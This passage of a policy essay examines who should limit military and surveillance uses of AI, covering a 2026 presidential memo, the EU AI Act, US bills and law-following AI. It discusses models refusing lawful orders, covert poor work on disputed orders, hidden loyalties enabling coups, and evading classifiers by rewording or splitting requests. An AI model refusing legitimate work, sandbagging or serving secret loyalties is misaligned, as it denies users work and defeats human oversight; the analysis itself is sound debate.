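| Separate deployments | The agency, not the person | No | No | Mixed agencies, joint teams and copied results |
| Limits on databases and tools | Relies on the account | Only if linked to current orders or warrants | Indirectly, by limiting the data | Pasted files and inference from permitted data |
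| Classifiers | No | No | Partly, from the text | False alarms, rewording and split requests |
| Trained refusals | Only if the system supplies it | Only if the system supplies it | Partly, from the text | Refusals of lawful requests |
| Switchable knowledge | No | No | No | Cannot separate tasks that use the same skills |
| Tamper-evident logs | Relies on the account | Yes, afterwards | Often, afterwards | Work only if someone independent reads them |

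## Who should set the limits: companies, commanders, legislatures or the model itself?

Someone has to set a role restriction before a classifier or a log can enforce it. The Pentagon, AI developers and Congress all have some claim to that job. A few researchers would give part of the job to the AI model, by training it to refuse illegal orders as a soldier should.

### Commanders and elected officials

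The Pentagon holds that a supplier should have no veto over a lawful operation. Thayer, whose think tank filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit case, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks a company cannot make itself part of military systems and also keep control over what they do, because decisions about war belong to people who answer to the public, such as a president whom Americans can vote out, and not to the head of an AI company.

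This argument gets stronger as the military relies more on a single supplier. If an army has five models and one developer bans a task, a commander can use another model, but if it has only one, the developer's ban in effect limits what the army can do.

The weak point of a "lawful use" standard is that the officials who want a disputed operation are also the first to decide whether it is legal. The Pentagon told its task force in Los Angeles that crowd control and traffic control were lawful there, and a federal judge disagreed only after soldiers had done both. Elections also give unpopular protesters little protection, since most voters may be glad to see the police watch them.

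President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It gives them these instructions, among others:

- They must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
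- They must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memo's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.
- They may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".
- The Pentagon must update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year.

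The surveillance instruction mostly repeats existing law, so an agency that may lawfully buy location records could still analyse them with AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memo "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That criticism seems harsh but mostly fair. The memo does make commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties, which gives an inspector a duty to hold them to. But it also states that nobody can enforce the memo in court.

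The memo also does little to keep military AI separate from the FBI's. Its addressees include the FBI director and the Secretary of Homeland Security. It directs agencies to share customised AI tools "to support multiple missions where possible", and orders military and intelligence leaders to start joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days. Sharing makes sense when two agencies would otherwise both pay for the same translation software. The exchanges must respect existing legal authorities, so FISA's rules still apply. But the memo sets no limits of its own on what the shared tools and data can be used for, and a shared exchange makes it easier for a tool built for foreign intelligence to be used in a domestic investigation.

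### Companies

Anthropic defended its limits by arguing that the law had not caught up with AI and that a supplier may decline work. Congress's deadlines support the first claim. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. A developer that discovers a dangerous new ability can restrict it within the same week.

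Companies in other industries have refused to supply products for lawful government work. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the sale of its drugs to stop American prisons from using them in executions. Few people thought the company owed the states those drugs. Some states turned to small pharmacies that mix drugs to order, several passed laws to hide their suppliers' names, and Alabama began executing people with nitrogen gas in 2024. The refusals made executions harder to carry out but did not settle whether states should execute people. An AI developer's refusal would probably have less effect, because a user on the Pentagon's platform can switch to another model in seconds.

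The limits a company sets also depend on its motives. A developer that could block a lawful investigation might block one into its own investors, or refuse to serve agencies run by a party it dislikes. White House officials suspected Anthropic of something like this in 2025. The evidence was thin, but there might be stronger evidence against a future developer.

A company that announces its limits before signing a contract leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, whereas one that cuts off a unit during a mission may get people killed. The June memo is right to worry about the second case, but its language could cover both. An official could argue that a contract term against domestic surveillance gives the supplier a way to "prevent use" of the system, and conclude that the government should end its contracts with a company that insists on such terms.

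### The model itself

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose a check that would work even when nobody at the company is watching. They argue that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design AI agents (systems that can carry out computer tasks about as well as a human expert) to comply strictly with a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law. They call an agent without this limit an AI "henchman".

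Lawyers have long discussed building legal rules into software, but they mostly assumed programmers would translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because current models can read a statute and reason about it. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving the agents rights.

The strongest reason for such a design comes from the history of coups. When hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit did not carry out a plan to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers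 and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve the state, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. The paper's remedies include rules against AI systems helping with a coup and independent checks for hidden loyalties.

The same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. If a sheriff uses a model to compile files on local critics, he doesn't need a deputy to do it, so only the model can refuse.

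#### Who decides what is unlawful?

American soldiers may generally presume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A developer could train a model to the same standard, so that it would refuse to help arrest the members of a parliament or fire on a peaceful crowd. The model would probably still have helped with the cordons in Los Angeles, because their illegality was not obvious. No soldier there is known to have reported a violation.

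A model with a lower threshold would need a rule for whose view of the law to follow. Suppose officers had asked it to plan a cordon for an immigration raid in July 2025. If it followed the Pentagon's lawyers, it would have helped. If it followed the courts, it would have had no ruling to apply until September, and an appeals court put that ruling on hold two days later. If it relied on its own interpretation of the act, it might have refused from the start, but its developer would then have settled, through training, a question that judges had not.

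Whoever interprets the law for the model gains power over how it is used. If the model accepts the executive's reading, it offers little protection against a president whose lawyers approve everything. If it relies on its own reading, the Pentagon can fairly complain that a company has regained its veto through the model. The courts are a better authority than either, but they often rule months after the event.

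This makes the proposal more convincing for coups than for role restrictions. Almost everyone can recognise that cancelling an election breaks the rules, but whether a Guard sergeant may send a chart of 40 names to a detective depends on the unit's duty status, a Pentagon instruction and possibly state law, and the model may not have been given any of the facts.

#### What a wrong refusal costs

One soldier's refusal affects one unit, whereas every copy of a model tends to give the same answer. Suppose a president gives an illegal order to 100 officers, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is above 99%. If 100 copies of one model replace them, all responding alike, and the model has a 5% chance of recognising the order as illegal and refusing, the chance that at least one copy refuses is only 5%. These figures exaggerate the difference,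 because real officers influence each other and one refusal does not stop a coup, but a single officer can still warn colleagues, a judge or a newspaper.

Uniformity could also be an advantage. If training raised the model's chance of refusing to 95%, the president would probably face 100 refusals at once. But a model that classified a lawful order as illegal could stop work in every unit that used it, perhaps during an attack.

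Using several suppliers would reduce that risk, because different models make different mistakes. But it would also let an officer try each model until one agreed.

The harm from a wrong refusal depends mainly on how much time there is and whether people can take over. If a model wrongly refuses to analyse a detective's file, an analyst can do the work by hand the next day, but if it wrongly refuses to identify an incoming missile, people may not have time to do it themselves. A developer could therefore set a low threshold for refusing to help investigate people at home and a very high one for refusing to help defend against an attack.

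An army with enough human analysts to do work that a model wrongly refuses can also use them when the refusal is correct, which limits the protection the model provides, although the army must still find people willing to do the job. Once those analysts are gone, correct and mistaken refusals both become much harder to get around.

The model should refuse openly, whatever its threshold for refusal. If it secretly did poor work on orders it considered illegal, commanders could not trust any of its output, and nobody could ask a lawyer whether the model was right.

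A developer that trained such a model today would also take a legal risk, since the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's trained-in restrictions as a reason to doubt its product. An agency could also run an open-weight model and remove its refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require law-following agents in sensitive government work. On that view, a model's refusal enforces the legislature's rules and can't do much if the legislature hasn't written any.

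### Legislatures

EFF and Tillipman both argue that protections against military AI need a firmer basis than a company's terms or an administration's policy. The June memo is evidence for this. It rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the guidance issued under it, which had lasted less than 20 months. That guidance had told national security agencies not to use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights.

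The Pentagon has responded to worries about surveillance by saying that its existing guidelines already prohibit using AI to help the military conduct mass surveillance, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. If so, a statute with the same content would add few restrictions on the department, but a later defence secretary could not revoke it alone.

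Congress is not a reliable guardian either. It made the first large exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act during the drug war, and it gave presidents the broad wording of the Insurrection Act. It also legislates slowly, and detailed rules about technology go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress writes detailed rules on autonomous weapons, it could let them expire after a year or two so that members have to reconsider them. An expiry date would be risky for a limit on surveillance, because the public would lose that protection if Congress deadlocked, whereas the expiry of Section 702 in June 2026 removed a government power.

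### The European Union's exemption for military use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the largest existing law that treats military and police AI differently. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work. An AI system that a private contractor uses only to analyse drone footage for an army is therefore exempt.

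Under Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory introduction, the exemption ends when somebody uses a military system for another purpose, such as law enforcement, even temporarily. The body using it must then make sure that it complies with the act. If a developer sells a system for both military and other purposes, the developer must comply from the start, but an army's use of it for defence remains exempt. The act would treat products built on most frontier models this way, since developers sell the same models to almost everyone.

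This test solves the problem that the French gendarmerie poses for a rule about "the armed forces". Gendarmes fall under the exemption when they are on a military operation abroad, but not when they are investigating burglaries in a village. A rule based only on their uniform or ministry would misclassify one of these activities.

The act is strictest about biometric identification, such as face recognition. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned police from identifying people in public places in real time and at a distance, with three exceptions:

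- to search for particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping and human trafficking, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in serious crimes on a set list, such as murder.

A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the results. The ban also covers anyone acting on behalf of the police, so a force could not avoid it by asking soldiers to run the cameras.

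The act classes searching recorded footage for a face as high-risk. It generally allows such searches, subject to duties on record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and requires police looking for a suspect to get approval within 48 hours. Other high-risk police uses include assessing the reliability of evidence and profiling people during an investigation. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to police uses, and the later one to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until December 2027, police still have to obey data protection law but not these parts of the act.

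The biggest weakness is that the act does not define "national security". The exemption applies whatever the type of body, so a police unit that watches a protest group as a threat to national security could claim it too. In a 2020 case about making phone companies keep customer data, the EU's highest court held that a government cannot escape EU law just by citing national security. But that case concerned duties on private companies, and it offers less help when the state runs the software itself and keeps the work secret.

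### The AI Guardrails Act

The American proposal closest to a role restriction is a bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced on 17 March 2026, two weeks after the Pentagon's formal designation of Anthropic. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) binds only the Department of Defense and would prohibit three uses of AI:

- launching or detonating a nuclear weapon
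- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people or groups in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis"
- using autonomous weapons to kill without appropriate human judgment and supervision.

The surveillance ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so the Pentagon could not avoid it by buying records from a broker. It protects anyone in the United States, including foreign students, whom OpenAI's contract might not cover. The Pentagon could never use AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, whatever legal basis it had.

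A summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* from Sen. Slotkin's office describes the bill as banning "domestic mass surveillance", but the word "mass" does not appear in the ban. The department would violate it by tracking even one person without a specific legal reason to track that person.

The Secretary of Defense could personally waive only the weapons ban, for a particular system and for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver, and that the weapon is no more likely than trained people doing the same job to act against a commander's intent. Congress would have to be told of each waiver within five days.

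Under the surveillance ban, the Guard sergeant might have an individualised basis for linking the 40 people's cars if the detective had evidence that each of them had taken part in arson. A list of people who had only posted about the protests would not qualify. But the bill does not define what counts as an individualised basis, and the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to interpret it. They could also argue that predicting who will attend the next march is meant to prevent violence, so its purpose is not "solely" to monitor protest.

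The bill has some gaps:

- It does not specify whether a Guard unit under a governor's command counts as part of the department.
- It has no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. The Pentagon would have to report on weapons waivers but not on surveillance.
- It has no emergency exception. After a flood, soldiers might want to map every active phone in the area to find survivors whose names nobody knows, and they would have no individual basis for doing so.

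The bill would not stop the detective from running the same search on a police model. Any role restriction on soldiers has this limit, so the police would need their own rules.

### The 2027 defence bill

Few bills about AI pass alone, so members of Congress try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy and passes almost every year. In June Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that she expected her bill to be in the Senate committee's starting text, which she saw as a sign of bipartisan agreement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had just introduced a rival bill that would also require senior defence officials to approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify Congress.

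The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. According to the committee's summary, it would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law, with a list of prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. The wording mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text requires human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they choose targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

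Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate text would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. But the Arms Control Association considers that text less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. The wording matters because a ban without Slotkin's wording on where the data came from, for example, would leave room to argue that analysing purchased records is not surveillance.

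The House took a narrower approach. A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a section that orders the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences decisions about the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues report that the Pentagon would have a year to do this and that the new policy must preserve human responsibility for the use of force. The section leaves most of the details to the Pentagon, while the Senate text sets many of them in law. The House section would not cover a soldier's search of protesters' posts unless the search influenced a decision to use force.

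Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed a different test in June. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would deny the Pentagon money for any AI system used for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant "if conducted by a law enforcement officer". It would preserve lawful foreign intelligence work. Soldiers would face the same constitutional standard as police, so an agency would gain nothing by handing a search to the army. But the government maintains that police need no warrant to buy records, so this test would probably miss the purchases that Slotkin's wording covers.

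| Text | Whom it covers | Rule on domestic surveillance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Department of Defense | Needs an individual legal basis, even for purchased data |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Department of Defense | Bars monitoring or profiling individuals, in less specific terms |
| House section on AI policy | Department of Defense | None, since it concerns the use of force |
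| Foushee's proposed amendment | Department of Defense spending | No money for surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it |
| June 2026 memorandum | All national security agencies | Bars what is already unauthorised or unlawful |

The Senate bill may also restrict the military's help to civilian agencies more directly. The contents list of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes a section headed "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security". The section sits among provisions on budgets and audits, so it may mainly concern funding, but a limit on funding that support could still keep military analysts and their software out of some immigration work. Another section would require officials to document spoken approvals of requests for assistance. That would have helped in Los Angeles, where the Pentagon first gave its exceptions orally.

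The full House has passed its version. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called on Congress to include robust limits in the final act. As of 18 November, Congress had still not decided whether to use the bill to renew Section 702.

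The House and Senate have to agree on one text, and negotiators could drop a surveillance ban that appears in only one version. If the chambers do not finish before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the defence bill and Slotkin's bill will both lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
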